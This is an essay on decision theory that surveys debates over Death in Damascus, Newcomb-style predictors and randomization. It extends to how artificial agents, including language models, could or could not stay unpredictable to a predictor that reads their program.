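The philosopher James Joyce holds that a rational agent has to go through a process like this, because each calculation gives it free information. Soares and Levinstein illustrate his view with a man who values survival at $1,000 and must pay $1 to reach Aleppo. If he is 90% sure he will stay, staying is worth $100 and fleeing $899. He considers himself rational, so this result is evidence that he will flee, and therefore that Death is in Aleppo. He should revise his beliefs and calculate again. He ends up with a 0.5005 probability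 of staying, slightly more than half because the trip costs a dollar.

Under CDT, deliberation in Newcomb's problem leads all the way to two-boxing, so it doesn't end in a tie of this kind. Deliberation ends in a tie only when the act that looks better depends on what the predictor did.

Causal theorists disagree about what the man should do once he is torn. According to Lu's *On Dicing with Death* (2018), Joyce allows him to pick either city or to mix them in any proportion. Soares and Levinstein report that Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT tells the man only what to believe at this point, not what to do.

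### Harper's chance device

Harper thinks such a man has "reasoned himself into becoming a chance device". If he notices he is leaning towards one city, his reasoning returns him to even odds. If he then had to choose, or chose on a whim, he would in effect carry out a fifty-fifty mixed strategy without an external coin.

This also gives the man a rational option. Harper holds that only ratifiable options are rational. Neither city is ratifiable, but the even mixture is. If death is worth −100 and survival 0, the mixture guarantees an average of −50 whatever Death does. Harper says this assumes that Death can predict which mixture the man adopts but not the outcome of the chance device, "internal or external". That assumption is reasonable for a coin, but it is much harder to justify for a whim.

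Even if the assumption holds, the man's indecision may not give him the best odds. In a variant of Harper's, the man can visit his mother in Damascus, which adds 5 to the value of being there whether he lives or dies. Harper says that deliberation still leads to one half, and that one half still gives the best guarantee, now −47.5. The guarantee is correct, but where deliberation ends depends on the man's beliefs about Death. If he thinks the chance of meeting Death in Damascus is the same as his own chance x of staying, the two cities are tied when

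5 − 100x = −100(1 − x),

so x = 0.525. Harper uses this method for another problem in the same paper. If Death in fact goes to the likelier city, he will catch the man 52.5% of the time. If being in Damascus were worth an extra 50, the tie would come at x = 0.75, and Death would catch him three quarters of the time. Deliberation leads to the odds at which the acts look equally good, and these can make the agent quite easy to predict.

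Weirich (1986), in *Decisions in Dynamic Settings*, objects that Harper's solution depends on being able to mix. Weirich considers agents who can't randomize, perhaps because the world is deterministic or because randomizing carries a heavy penalty. In Death in Damascus, Harper's rule then recommends nothing. Weirich thinks it does worse in a game of Skyrms's with three shells, where a very good predictor places the money as follows:

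| Predictor expects | Under shell 1 | Under shell 2 | Under shell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell 1 | 10 cents | nothing | nothing |
| Shell 2 | nothing | $10 | $100 |
| Shell 3 | nothing | $200 | $20 |

An agent who picks a shell without mixing can expect 10 cents, $10 or $20, depending on the shell. Only shell 1, the 10-cent option, is ratifiable, because someone sure of taking shell 2 would prefer shell 3, and vice versa. Without mixing, Harper's rule therefore selects shell 1. If the agent can mix, Harper recommends mixing shells 2 and 3. An even mixture averages at least $55 if the predictor expects one of those two shells and can't foresee the draw.

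Harper regards cases without ratifiable acts as pathological and doesn't mind if CDT recommends nothing in them. Weirich thinks a general theory should cover these cases, and proposes a rule that discards an option only if someone sure of taking it would prefer another, and no chain of further improvements leads from that other option back to the first. From the remaining options, the rule selects the one that has the best outcome when the predictor expects it. Neither agent randomizes under this rule: in Skyrms's game the agent takes shell 3 for $20, and in Damascus the man goes wherever dying is less unpleasant.

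A penalty on conscious randomizing, like Nozick's, wouldn't apply to someone who is merely undecided, but a predictor could penalize indecision as well. Weirich (1988), in *Hierarchical Maximization of Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, later described Harper's proposal as requiring that mixed strategies be "freely available", and even a small charge for using the coin matters.

### Dicing with Death

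In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed published a counterexample to CDT under the title "Dicing with Death". A merchant offers the man in Damascus the use of a fair coin for a small fee. Death has predicted whether he will accept, but can't foresee how the coin will land. Lu reproduces Ahmed's calculation, in which survival is worth 10. Let d be the fee, and g the man's probability that Death is in Damascus. Under CDT,

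- staying in Damascus = 10(1 − g)
- going to Aleppo = 10g
- using the coin = 5 − d

The first two values add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. One of the cities therefore always looks better than the coin by at least d, so under CDT the agent should not pay even a tiny fee.

Suppose Death is right 99% of the time about people who simply choose a city. They receive an average of 0.1, while people who use the coin for a fee of 0.1 receive an average of 4.9. EDT recommends the coin for any fee below 4.9, or more generally below 10R − 5, where R is Death's accuracy about people who don't use the coin. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false.

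Soares and Levinstein give the same argument with a coin that costs $1 and a life worth $1,000. Under CDT the coin is worth $499 and one of the cities is always worth at least $500, so a CDT agent refuses the coin. They find it hard to believe that even committed defenders of CDT would do the same.

A causal theorist might hope that risk aversion would make the man pay for the coin. Solomon, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, uses risk aversion to defend CDT in a similar problem, but concedes that it isn't a complete defense in Ahmed's. To a man who is evenly torn, walking to Aleppo looks like the same gamble as the coin, without the fee.

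### What can Death foresee?

Schwarz (2017), in *Dicing with death*, replies that Ahmed's argument neglects deliberation. A causal theorist can't settle on either city, so he ends up torn between them, and something other than reasoning must break the tie. From his own point of view, that process is as random as a coin. To conclude that he will die, Ahmed has to assume that Death can foresee how the tie will break, although Death can't foresee the toss. Schwarz considers all four combinations and gives these average payoffs:

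| Death can foresee | Following CDT | Following EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5, by remaining torn | 5 − d, by using the coin |
| Only the coin | 5, by remaining torn | 0, by deciding on Aleppo |
| Only how the tie breaks | apparently 0, by remaining torn | 5 − d, by using the coin |
| Both | apparently 0, by remaining torn | 0, whatever the choice |

CDT does better in the first two cases, EDT does better in the third, and they seem to do equally well in the fourth. So the first two look like counterexamples to EDT.

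The comparison is a little unfair to EDT. If Death can foresee only the coin, an evidential theorist expects to die in either city and so also has a tie to break. If Death can't foresee how the theorist breaks it, the theorist also survives half the time. Schwarz gets a payoff of 0 by supposing that the theorist firmly decides on Aleppo, which EDT permits but doesn't require.

### When Death foresees only the indecision

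The third case is the one Ahmed needs. Schwarz doubts that CDT really recommends remaining torn here. Skyrms's models value a state of indecision as a weighted average of the acts, which would be 5. But if Death can foresee how the tie will break, a man who remains torn is certain to die, so remaining torn is worth 0. Meanwhile, he doesn't know where Death is waiting, so a straight decision for either city looks worth 5. He therefore has a reason to stop being torn, but whatever he does instead, he will have a reason to change that too:

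| What the man is sure he will do | What it is worth | What the best alternative seems worth |
|---|---|---|
| Go to a particular city | 0 | 10, by going to the other |
| Remain evenly torn | 0 | 5, by deciding on either city |
| Use the coin | 5 − d | 5, by deciding on either city |

Leaning unevenly doesn't help, since he is still certain to die and the city he leans away from looks worth more than 5. No choice or state of indecision is therefore rational under CDT. Schwarz admits that this is awkward, but finds it intuitively appealing. Suppose the man had to give up his arms to use the coin. Under EDT, using it might still be rational. But once he was fairly sure he would use it, going straight to Aleppo would seem to offer the same chance of survival and let him keep his arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they assume one of the options must be rational and can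 see that neither city is.

He considers three responses: that every option is wrong, that decision theory provides no guidance, or that it needs an extra rule for choosing among unstable options. A rule that picks the unstable option with the highest value would select the coin.

The table gives another reason to favour the coin. A man who is sure he will use it seems to lose only d by not changing his mind, while a man who is sure he will go to Aleppo seems to lose 10. Even the loss of d is doubtful, because the coin user would gain d by changing his mind only if Death had failed to foresee the change. An extra rule that selects the coin therefore seems the best of the three responses, but adopting it concedes much of Ahmed's point, since CDT's ordinary calculation never favours the coin.

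In a later post, *Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), Schwarz gives a sharper example without a coin. Death always foresees how indecision will resolve, but is right about decisions made without wavering only 60% of the time. A man who remains torn is certain to die, while one who just picks a city has a 40% chance of surviving. It seems he should pick one, although neither choice is ratifiable.

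The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objected in a comment that the theory would contradict itself if it treated indecision as an option. In the case where a torn man is certain to die, choosing that option would be as bad as death whichever city Death is in. The standard calculation still produces an equilibrium, in which the man gives indecision zero probability and each city one half. But a man with those probabilities is undecided, so the theory would both require indecision and forbid it. Schwarz replied that indecision is a state deliberation can end in, not an option, and that its value must include anything bad that comes with it. The even split is then no longer an equilibrium, which removes the contradiction, but there is also no longer a guarantee that every problem has an equilibrium.

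### How would Death know?

Lu defends CDT by asking how Death could foresee the result of the man's indecision. If people can become chance devices in the way Harper describes, nobody needs to pay a merchant for one. The man could also toss the penny he was about to hand over. Ahmed's example therefore works only if Death can foresee how the man will break the tie and the man has no coin he can toss for free.

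Lu considers two ways Death might predict the man's choice. Death might fit statistical models to the man's past behaviour. But the man has never had an appointment with Death before, so even a record of going to Aleppo every Monday is weak evidence of what he will do now. Alternatively, Death might simulate the man's reasoning in full. But that reasoning leads only to a tie, so Lu thinks the simulation would too.

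The objection to statistics seems right if Death has to be almost perfect, but the objection to simulation is weaker. Something in the man's brain must eventually break the tie, and a sufficiently detailed simulation could include it. Perhaps he has a habit of breaking ties the same way, which Death could know about even if the man doesn't. Soares and Levinstein assume that Death can predict any mental randomizing, because otherwise he couldn't be the near-perfect predictor the original problem requires.

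Lu also argues that the intuition in favour of the coin is mistaken even if Death has this power. In Lu's example, you are taking a penalty against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of the shots he faces. You have a gadget that randomizes the direction of your kick at the last moment but leaves a small scar. If the goalkeeper works by watching your muscles and face, you should use it. If he instead makes his prediction as you step onto the pitch and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks you shouldn't, because nothing you do can affect which way he dives. Lu likens Death's appointment book to this second goalkeeper.

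However, if the second goalkeeper really saves 99% of ordinary shots, players who use the gadget will score about half the time and the others about one time in a hundred. It is hard to see why a player who believed those figures would worry about a scar. Anyone reluctant to use the gadget may doubt that a goalkeeper could save shots with his eyes closed. Lu expects this objection and answers that we should then doubt Death's powers too. That is a fair reason to doubt that the problem could arise, but it doesn't show that refusing the coin would be rational if it did.

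Soares and Levinstein would buy the coin on the basis of functional decision theory. If the man's decision procedure selected Aleppo, Aleppo would be written in Death's book, and the man would die. If it selected the coin, the book would show only that he was going to randomize, and Death would have to guess the city. Buying the coin is therefore worth $499, while deciding outright on either city is worth at most $0. They think it doesn't matter whether Death runs a copy of the man or just has a reliable book, as long as the book's contents depend on how the man decides.

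Lu accepts that causal theorists would do badly if the case were genuine and they couldn't mix for free, but attributes this to bad luck, as defenders of two-boxing do. This defence is less convincing here than in Newcomb's problem, where a two-boxer can say that she never had a chance at the million because her opaque box was empty. But the man who refuses the coin has the same options as the man who buys it, since each faces one city with Death in it and one that is safe, and the merchant offers both the same coin.

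### Why a tie may not be random

Even if Death can't foresee the outcome of any chance device, it isn't clear why an undecided agent should have the right odds of going to each city. At the tie, both cities are worth 5 to the man, so every mixture of them is worth 5 too. A 70–30 mixture seems as good to him as an even one, and so does staying in Damascus. Gibbard makes this point about games in general in *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*. If a mixed strategy is rational, expected utility theory implies that each move it might select is rational, and so is any other lottery over the same moves. He and Edward McClennen, whose paper he was discussing, find it strange that many games have only equilibria of this kind.

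Harper would answer that the man's reasoning corrects any lean, but it can correct only a lean he notices. Suppose he believes he is evenly torn but actually stays in Damascus 70% of the time because he is already there. Death can then catch him 70% of the time by waiting in Damascus. The man can't discover this from his calculation, because it uses his beliefs about what he will do rather than how often he actually does it.

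A predictor can also exploit the way an agent deliberates. Gallow describes the orthodox version of CDT as recommending whatever looks best at the time, whether or not deliberation has reached an equilibrium. Under that rule, a man who starts 60% inclined towards Damascus and acts after one calculation will go to Aleppo. If Death knows the man's initial inclination and how long he deliberates, Death can work out which city he will choose and wait for him there.

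Indecision works like a coin only if the predictor doesn't know some fact about how the agent resolves it. An agent that needs to be unpredictable would do better to notice when it is torn and use private randomness with odds it chose deliberately. If its options are exactly tied, randomizing leaves the agent no worse off, provided that using the coin has no drawback of its own.

### The cost of varying between good options

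Exact ties are rare, but an agent can also vary between options that are nearly tied. Suppose it has k options, all within e of the best, and picks one with equal probability. The best option costs nothing and each of the others costs at most e, so the average cost is at most

(k − 1)e/k,

which is always less than e. A predictor that knows all the options and their odds, but not the draw, can name the right option only 1/k of the time.

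For example, a courier might have four routes, the fastest taking 30 minutes and the others up to 34. Drawing one at random, with equal chances, adds at most three minutes to the average trip, and a thief who knows everything except the draw can guess the route correctly only a quarter of the time.

Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much the agent loses when the predictor is right. Call that loss L. If the predictor can perfectly foresee an agent that always takes the best option, that agent loses L every time. An agent that varies loses at most (k − 1)e/k through worse options and L/k through correct predictions, so it saves at least

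(k − 1)(L − e)/k.

The saving is positive whenever e is less than L. The courier should vary the route if meeting the thief is worse than a four-minute delay. More routes increase the saving if they are about as good, but e grows if they are much slower.

The calculation assumes that the predictor affects the agent only by catching it and adds no separate penalty for randomizing. It therefore doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, where the agent gains nothing just by making the predictor wrong more often.

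### Newcomb insurance

A different version of Newcomb's problem does leave a causal theorist torn. Neal discusses a two-stage version called Newcomb insurance, which he takes from a 2014 book by Ahmed. The opaque box contains either $100 or nothing, according to the usual prediction, and the transparent box is empty. After choosing one box or two, but before seeing what is in the opaque one, the participant must bet on the predictor. A bet that the prediction was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. Both bets are fair if the predictor is 75% accurate. The total payoffs are:

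| Plan | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

Whatever the prediction was, the fourth plan pays $50 more than the first, and the second pays $50 more than the third. If the agent is choosing between whole plans, CDT therefore rules out the first and third, which bet on the predictor being right. The choice between the other two resembles the choice between Damascus and Aleppo in the Death in Damascus problem, because choosing either one is evidence that the other would pay more.

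Suppose the predictor is 80% accurate. A participant who is sure she will take two boxes thinks there is only a 20% chance that it expected one-boxing. Taking two boxes is then worth $15 and taking one $75, so she prefers to take one. If she becomes sure of taking one box, taking two seems worth $135, so she changes her mind again. Neal says she has no stable belief and decision to settle on. In Skyrms's model, she would settle on a probability of one half for each act.

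If Harper is right, following CDT makes the agent's choice work like a coin toss. But a predictor that can't foresee how she breaks the tie will be right about her only half the time, not 80% of the time. Neal raises a similar difficulty for a predictor that relies on statistics about people's past choices. If its data don't allow enough accuracy, it can change the payoffs so that less accuracy is needed and collect new data, but the process might converge on an accuracy of one half. He considers this an empirical question, because not every participant will reason in an unstable way. But he ultimately argues that Newcomb insurance is impossible without something fantastic, such as simulating people's thoughts.

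CDT also seems to give inconsistent advice about the bet. After choosing her boxes, a participant who still trusts the 80% figure will expect to gain $5 by betting that the prediction was right, although CDT ruled out both plans with that bet at the start. But a participant who knows that she broke a tie unpredictably should expect the predictor to be right only half the time. Betting that it was wrong then gains her $25 on average, so she has no reason to abandon her plan. Her total averages $75, whichever boxes she took. Someone who firmly decides to take one box, and then bets that the 80% accurate predictor was right, does better, averaging $85.

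Neal argues that if the predictor simulates thoughts almost perfectly, CDT and EDT recommend the same sensible decision, once CDT has dealt with the instability. His reasoning about the standard problem suggests how CDT could reach that decision. Suppose the participant plans to take one box and bet that the prediction was right, which pays $125 if it was, and thinks she is equally likely to be real or simulated. If she is real, switching to two boxes and the opposite bet gains her $50. If she is simulated, switching makes the predictor expect two-boxing, and the real participant loses $75 instead of winning $125. The possible $200 loss outweighs the possible $50 gain, so she keeps to her plan.

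## Could an artificial agent defeat a predictor that can read its program?

To simulate a person, a predictor would have to measure the person's brain, and Neal doubts that any measurement could be exact enough to predict everyone. Some people's choices depend on whether they recall a particular memory or a pencil lead breaks, so even a slightly inaccurate simulation would sometimes choose differently. An artificial agent on an ordinary digital computer is much easier to predict. Although the hardware obeys quantum physics, engineers design these computers so that their contents can be copied exactly. If the agent's surroundings are artificial too, Neal says, the predictor can run a copy of the agent in identical surroundings on a faster computer and learn its choice before the original starts to deliberate.

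Neal treats this as a different problem from Newcomb's, which is about how people should choose, and he thinks it is unclear whether the right decision is the same for an AI. He also mentions an exception to perfect prediction, an agent that receives video from outside the computer. The prediction is perfect only if the copy receives everything that affects the original, and a copy run in advance can't receive video that hasn't been recorded yet.

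### What the predictor has to copy

A predictor usually needs more than the agent's program to predict what the agent will do. The same program can behave differently after different experiences, so the predictor also needs the contents of the agent's memory and any inputs the agent will receive while it decides. If the program uses random numbers, the predictor needs those too.

Programs often get their random numbers from a pseudorandom generator. A toy version multiplies the current number by 5, adds 3, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 16. Starting from a seed of 7, it produces 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5 and so on, going through every number from 0 to 15 before repeating. Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem draws the next number and takes both boxes if it is below 4. A predictor that has the program but not the seed can work out only that p, the probability of one-boxing, is 0.75,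 because 12 of the 16 possible seeds lead to one-boxing. A predictor that also knows the seed is 7 can calculate that the first number will be 6 and that the agent will therefore take one box.

The generator's seed or current state is stored in the agent's memory, so if a predictor copies that memory, the copy will draw the same numbers as the original. This is why *Cheating Omega* says that its two-coin plan needs a hardware source of randomness rather than an algorithm when the predictor is sufficiently advanced.

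### How much a secret seed can hide

A predictor might be able to read the agent's code but not its memory. If the seed was chosen at random and the predictor has never seen any of the generator's output, no amount of computing power will tell it which seed the agent has. It can only list every possible seed and what each would lead to. The seed is then as good as a coin tossed earlier and kept covered.

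Computing power starts to matter once the predictor has watched the agent make some choices. With the toy generator, seeing the agent take both boxes once leaves four possible seeds, and seeing it do so again leaves two. A third choice identifies the seed, and the predictor then knows every later choice.

A cryptographic generator might have a seed of 128 binary digits, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Each fair toss the predictor observes rules out about half of them, so roughly 128 tosses would identify the seed in principle. But a computer testing a trillion seeds a second would need about ten billion billion years to test them all. Cryptographers also try to design generators so that no feasible calculation from past outputs predicts the next one noticeably better than chance. Against a predictor with realistic computing power, such a generator is as good as a coin while the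 seed stays secret.

The seed also has to be hard to guess. A program might use its start time in milliseconds as the seed. If the predictor knows the day, there are only 86.4 million possibilities, and an ordinary computer can test them very quickly.

Oesterheld and colleagues discuss randomness that depends on computing power in another setting, bets on the digits of π. An agent can take either a certain 0.6 or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π. Because the digit is a fixed mathematical fact, under standard decision theory the agent should calculate it before choosing. No realistic agent can do this. Taking the 0.6 seems sensible, because the digit is worth only 0.5 on average to an agent that can't predict it. Oesterheld and colleagues call a sequence random, relative to a limit on computing time, if no rule that runs within the limit can pick out a set of rounds with a different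 average. The example assumes that the digits of π are hard to predict, and they say they know of no proof that guessing the nth digit better than chance takes even n steps.

An agent could base its choice on a distant digit of π instead of a coin flip, but a secret seed would protect it better. The agent has to compute the digit before acting on it, and a predictor with a faster computer could compute the same digit first.

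### Randomness from outside the program

A hardware random number generator measures a physical process, such as electrical noise or a quantum event, and turns the measurements into digits. Unlike a seed, these digits don't exist yet when the predictor copies the agent, so even a perfect copy of the agent's memory doesn't contain them.

The agent needs to read its hardware source of randomness after the predictor has finished. Many programs use such a source only once, to choose a seed, and then rely on a pseudorandom generator. If the predictor copies the agent after that, the copy includes the seed, so the predictor can compute the same numbers as the agent.

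A predictor that controls the agent's whole environment can get around even a hardware random number generator. A program that requests a random number uses whatever the computer returns. The predictor could give a copy of the agent an ordinary string of random digits, see what the copy does, and later give the original the same string. The original could not tell from the digits that the predictor had used them before.

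The table shows what a predictor can foresee, assuming it knows the agent's other inputs, has enough time, and hasn't seen any earlier random choices.

| Predictor has | Agent with no randomness | Agent with a pseudorandom generator | Agent that reads a hardware source after the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program and ordinary memory, but not the seed | the act | only the odds | only the odds |
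| The program and all of the memory | the act | the act | only the odds |
| All of that, and control of every input | the act | the act | the act |

A predictor that reads the agent's program can learn the odds of each choice even when it can't tell which choice the agent will make, because a rule such as "take both boxes if the number is below 4" is part of the program. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor may need only those odds. Even with a perfect hardware source of random numbers, an agent that randomizes earns less on average than one that is certain to take one box if the predictor fills the opaque box with probability equal to the agent's chance of one-boxing, or leaves it empty whenever the agent randomizes.

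### Is it fair to assume that the agent can randomize?

In an appendix to their theory of rational learning, Oesterheld and colleagues argue that artificial agents can almost always randomize independently in practice. To predict the agent's choices, an adversary would need, besides the source code, the machine's exact state and the exact content of every unpredictable input, including video streams and hardware random numbers. They consider this assumption less realistic for people, for whom randomizing takes effort.

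They are still "conceptually bothered" by the assumption, because they think a theory of choice should assume as little as possible about the problems an agent will face. One can imagine an agent with no independent randomness. An agent inside somebody else's simulation, like the one in the last row of the table, seems a good example. It would be odd if a theory of learning worked only because such situations happen to be rare now.

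The appendix gives another reason for caution, which applies even to agents that can randomize. Researchers often judge a learning program by its regret, the amount by which some fixed act would have beaten the program's choices. In the simplified adversarial offer, the safe option pays ½, and the risky one pays 1 if the agent's program picks the safe one and nothing otherwise. An agent that never randomizes always has a regret of ½. If it plays safe, it gets ½ when the risky option would have paid 1, and if it takes the risk, it gets nothing when the safe option would have paid ½. An agent with independent randomness can reduce its regret to zero by tossing a fair coin, because both options then pay ½ on average.

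But a fair coin earns only ½, the same as always playing safe, whereas taking the risk a quarter of the time earns 9/16. Low regret is therefore not the same as a high reward when the payoffs depend on the agent's own odds. Oesterheld and colleagues show how far apart the two can be with a version of Newcomb's problem. An agent that picks the first act with probability p receives ¼ + p/2 for that act, and p/4 more than that for the other. Its average reward is

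¼ + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4,

and its regret is p²/4. Both increase with p:

| p | Average reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

An agent that minimizes its regret would choose p = 0 and get the lowest possible reward. They don't claim to settle what is rational in Newcomb's problem, but they find it undesirable for a standard of rationality to require this. So a learning agent can meet the usual standard if it is able to randomize, but that standard may be the wrong one for problems with predictors.

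### Computing the prediction and doing the opposite

An agent without any source of chance might instead work out what the predictor expects and do something else. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) that this makes some behaviour impossible to predict, even in a world without chance. He called an agent "contrapredictive" if proving the predictor wrong matters more to it than anything it could gain by choosing an option on its merits, as can happen in poker or war.

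Such an agent could randomize. With n options and a good randomizer, the predictor has a 1/n chance of guessing correctly. But the agent does better if it can reproduce the predictor's reasoning and avoid the option it predicted, because it then surprises the predictor every time. If a surprise is worth u, the improvement over randomizing is u/n, which is half the value of a surprise with two options and a tenth with ten.

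Scriven's proof assumes that the agent knows all the information the predictor relies on, including the predictor's methods, and can work out whatever follows from it before choosing. If this information implied a true prediction of the agent's choice, the agent could draw the same conclusion and would choose something else, making the prediction false. The information must therefore imply either a false prediction or none. A lucky guess doesn't count, because the predictor couldn't have had any confidence in it.

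Scriven also applied this to computers, since the desire to falsify predictions is "a simple matter to program". He concluded that a system can follow exact laws and be fully explainable afterwards without being predictable beforehand.

One could object that the agent is still predictable, because it will always do something other than what the predictor says. Scriven answers that this tells an onlooker very little when there are many options, since it rules out only one. With two options, it tells the onlooker which one the agent will choose, unless the agent is trying to mislead the onlooker too. The agent can't always mislead both the predictor and the onlooker, because with n options it can be sure of falsifying at most n − 1 different predictions.

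The assumption about information is demanding in Newcomb's problem, because the agent would have to know how the predictor works and what data it used, and the usual story includes very little about either. A predictor that can read the agent's program while keeping its own secret isn't vulnerable to Scriven's strategy. Scriven accepts that a predictor may have hidden data, but thinks its successes will tend to reveal this. The agent can then improve its estimate of what the predictor knows or fall back on randomizing.

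An agent that could compute the prediction would also know what is in the opaque box, as if both boxes were transparent. Neal repeats the observation that, in the transparent version, the predictor can't be right about a participant who takes both boxes when the million is there and one box when it isn't. It must either fill the box and lose $1,001,000, or leave it empty and give her nothing. If she instead takes one box when the million is there and both when it isn't, the predictor is right whatever it predicts. So an agent that does the opposite of the prediction reliably makes this predictor wrong, but it makes money only if the predictor fills the box anyway.

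### Who runs out of time?

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) found a gap in Scriven's argument. David Lewis, later a leading defender of causal decision theory, and Jane Richardson pointed out that the predictor's failure is interesting only if it had enough time and computing power to make its prediction. The agent must also have had enough time and computing power to reproduce that prediction. Scriven took for granted that both conditions could hold at once.

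The amount of calculation each side needs depends on how much the other side does. An agent might run the predictor's program for up to ten million steps, do the opposite of any prediction it gets in that time, and otherwise go left. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program in turn, with a limit of a hundred million steps. The agent can't finish simulating the predictor, because the predictor's calculation includes the agent's own and more, so it gives up after ten million steps and goes left. The predictor's simulation reaches that result, and it correctly predicts left. If the agent had the larger limit instead, it would see the predictor run out of time and guess blindly, and would do the opposite of the guess.

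For any agent with a fixed limit, there could therefore be a predictor with enough computing power to predict it, and for any predictor with a fixed limit, there could be an agent that escapes prediction. Lewis and Richardson accept both claims. They reject the further claim that there could be a single pair in which both finish their calculations. They think it is easy to accept this claim by mistake because the sentence "both can do enough" is ambiguous. They see no reason to believe it, and they consider the strange conclusion Scriven drew from it a good reason not to.

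Scriven might reply by giving the agent no limit, so that it can delay its choice until it has either reproduced the prediction or found that the predictor can't finish. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then be unlimited too. Neither could stop first, because the other would catch up and finish as well. Both would have to calculate forever, which Lewis and Richardson don't accept as possible even in principle.

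Knowing that the agent will do the opposite of its prediction doesn't help the predictor if the agent can follow its reasoning to the end. People often suggest that the predictor should reverse its prediction, but however many times it does so, the agent will reproduce the final prediction and violate it.

Lewis and Richardson's objection seems right, and it counts against the digital agent in Neal's example. The predictor has a faster computer and can pause the agent while it calculates, so the agent can't win by thinking harder. Randomizing, by contrast, doesn't require more computing power than the predictor has, as Lewis and Richardson mention in a note, but it makes the agent only as unpredictable as the randomizer.

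The same kind of argument limits the learning agents of Oesterheld and colleagues. Their standard is that an agent must test any strategy that keeps promising more than the agent expects to earn. Suppose an agent meets this standard for every strategy that a computer can run within a certain time. One possible strategy calculates what the agent is about to do, recommends something else, and promises the maximum reward. The agent can never test this strategy, because testing it means following its recommendation. If the agent ran within the time limit, so would the strategy, and the agent would fail the standard. The agent must therefore use more computing time than the strategies it judges.

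### An oracle that answers at random

In the examples so far, one side has had to run out of time. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano look for a way to let two agents reason about each other without either having an advantage. They start with two programs that play matching pennies and know each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, they go into an infinite loop. Even if they could avoid the loop, no prediction would be consistent. If the player who wants to match is going to play heads, the other will foresee this and play tails, and then the first should have played tails.

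More computing power doesn't solve this. A halting oracle is a hypothetical device that can tell whether any ordinary program will ever stop. A program with one could predict ordinary programs, but it couldn't in general predict other programs that have one.

Scriven's treatment of odds contains a clue to the solution, although he didn't use it this way. He claimed that an agent could falsify a prediction about its odds as easily as a prediction about a single act. If the predictor says that the agent will choose from a certain half of its options r% of the time, the agent can choose from that half (100 − r)% of the time. This works unless r is 50, in which case the prediction comes true.

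Fallenstein and colleagues imagine an oracle that a program can query about the probability that another program, or the program itself, will output 1. The oracle returns yes if that probability is greater than a number given in the query, and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, the oracle may answer at random, making a fresh random choice for each query.

Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is above one half. It outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

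- If 1 − x were above one half, the oracle would have to say yes every time. Then x would be 1, and the program would never output 1.
- If 1 − x were below one half, the oracle would have to say no every time. Then x would be 0, and the program would always output 1.

Both cases lead to a contradiction, so 1 − x must be exactly one half. It is consistent with the oracle's rules for the oracle to say yes half the time and for the program, which was designed to defeat a prediction about itself, to output 1 half the time.

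A cleverer program could ask the oracle the same question twice and compare the answers. Different answers would mean that the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly one half, so it could try to make that false by outputting 1 with probability 0.6. If the answers match, it does the opposite of what the oracle said. This fails too, because if the oracle says yes about 55% of the time, the program still outputs 1 exactly half the time. When a program asks only a limited number of questions, its chance of outputting 1 changes smoothly with the oracle's chance of saying yes, so there is always some chance of saying yes that makes the oracle's answers consistent with the program's behavior. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that one oracle can satisfy its rules for all programs that are sure to stop.

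They then build agents that use the oracle to make decisions by causal decision theory. The agent has a small helper program that outputs 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2,

where u₀ and u₁ are the values, between 0 and 1, of its two acts. This is above one half exactly when act 1 is better. If act 0 is worth 0.8 and act 1 is worth 0.6, the helper outputs 1 with probability 0.4. The agent asks the oracle whether the helper's probability is above one half, hears that it isn't, and performs act 0. If the acts are tied, the oracle may answer at random, and the agent does whatever the answer tells it.

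When such agents play each other, they always reach a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. In matching pennies, each plays heads with probability one half. If one favoured heads even slightly, the other could use the oracle to work out which side to play, and the first would then have no reason to favour heads. For every equilibrium of a game, there is also an oracle that would lead the agents to play it. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, so the agents don't need to flip coins themselves.

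This gives an exact model of an agent whose odds a predictor can learn without learning how the agent will act. A predictor with the same oracle can find the agent's odds to any precision by asking about one threshold after another. But the oracle answers the predictor and the agent independently, so the predictor can't find out which answer the agent will get. If both got the same answers, the agent would become predictable, as it does when a copy shares its random draws.

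Nobody can build this oracle on an ordinary computer, so it can't protect a real agent. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes strategies that are somewhat closer to computable. They are limit-computable, meaning that a computer can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right answer, though it may never be able to tell when they have. Some of these strategies come arbitrarily close to an equilibrium even when the players don't know the game's rules in advance. They are still of little use to an agent that has to choose by a deadline, because its latest approximation may be wrong.

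### Can language models toss a coin in their heads?

Most of today's artificial agents are built on language models, which already involve some chance. The model gives a probability to each possible next word, and the software running it draws one, usually with a pseudorandom generator. A predictor that has the model can calculate these probabilities, and if it also has the generator's seed, it can reproduce the draw. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of each final answer depends on everything the model might write along the way, and the predictor would probably have to estimate it by running the model many times.

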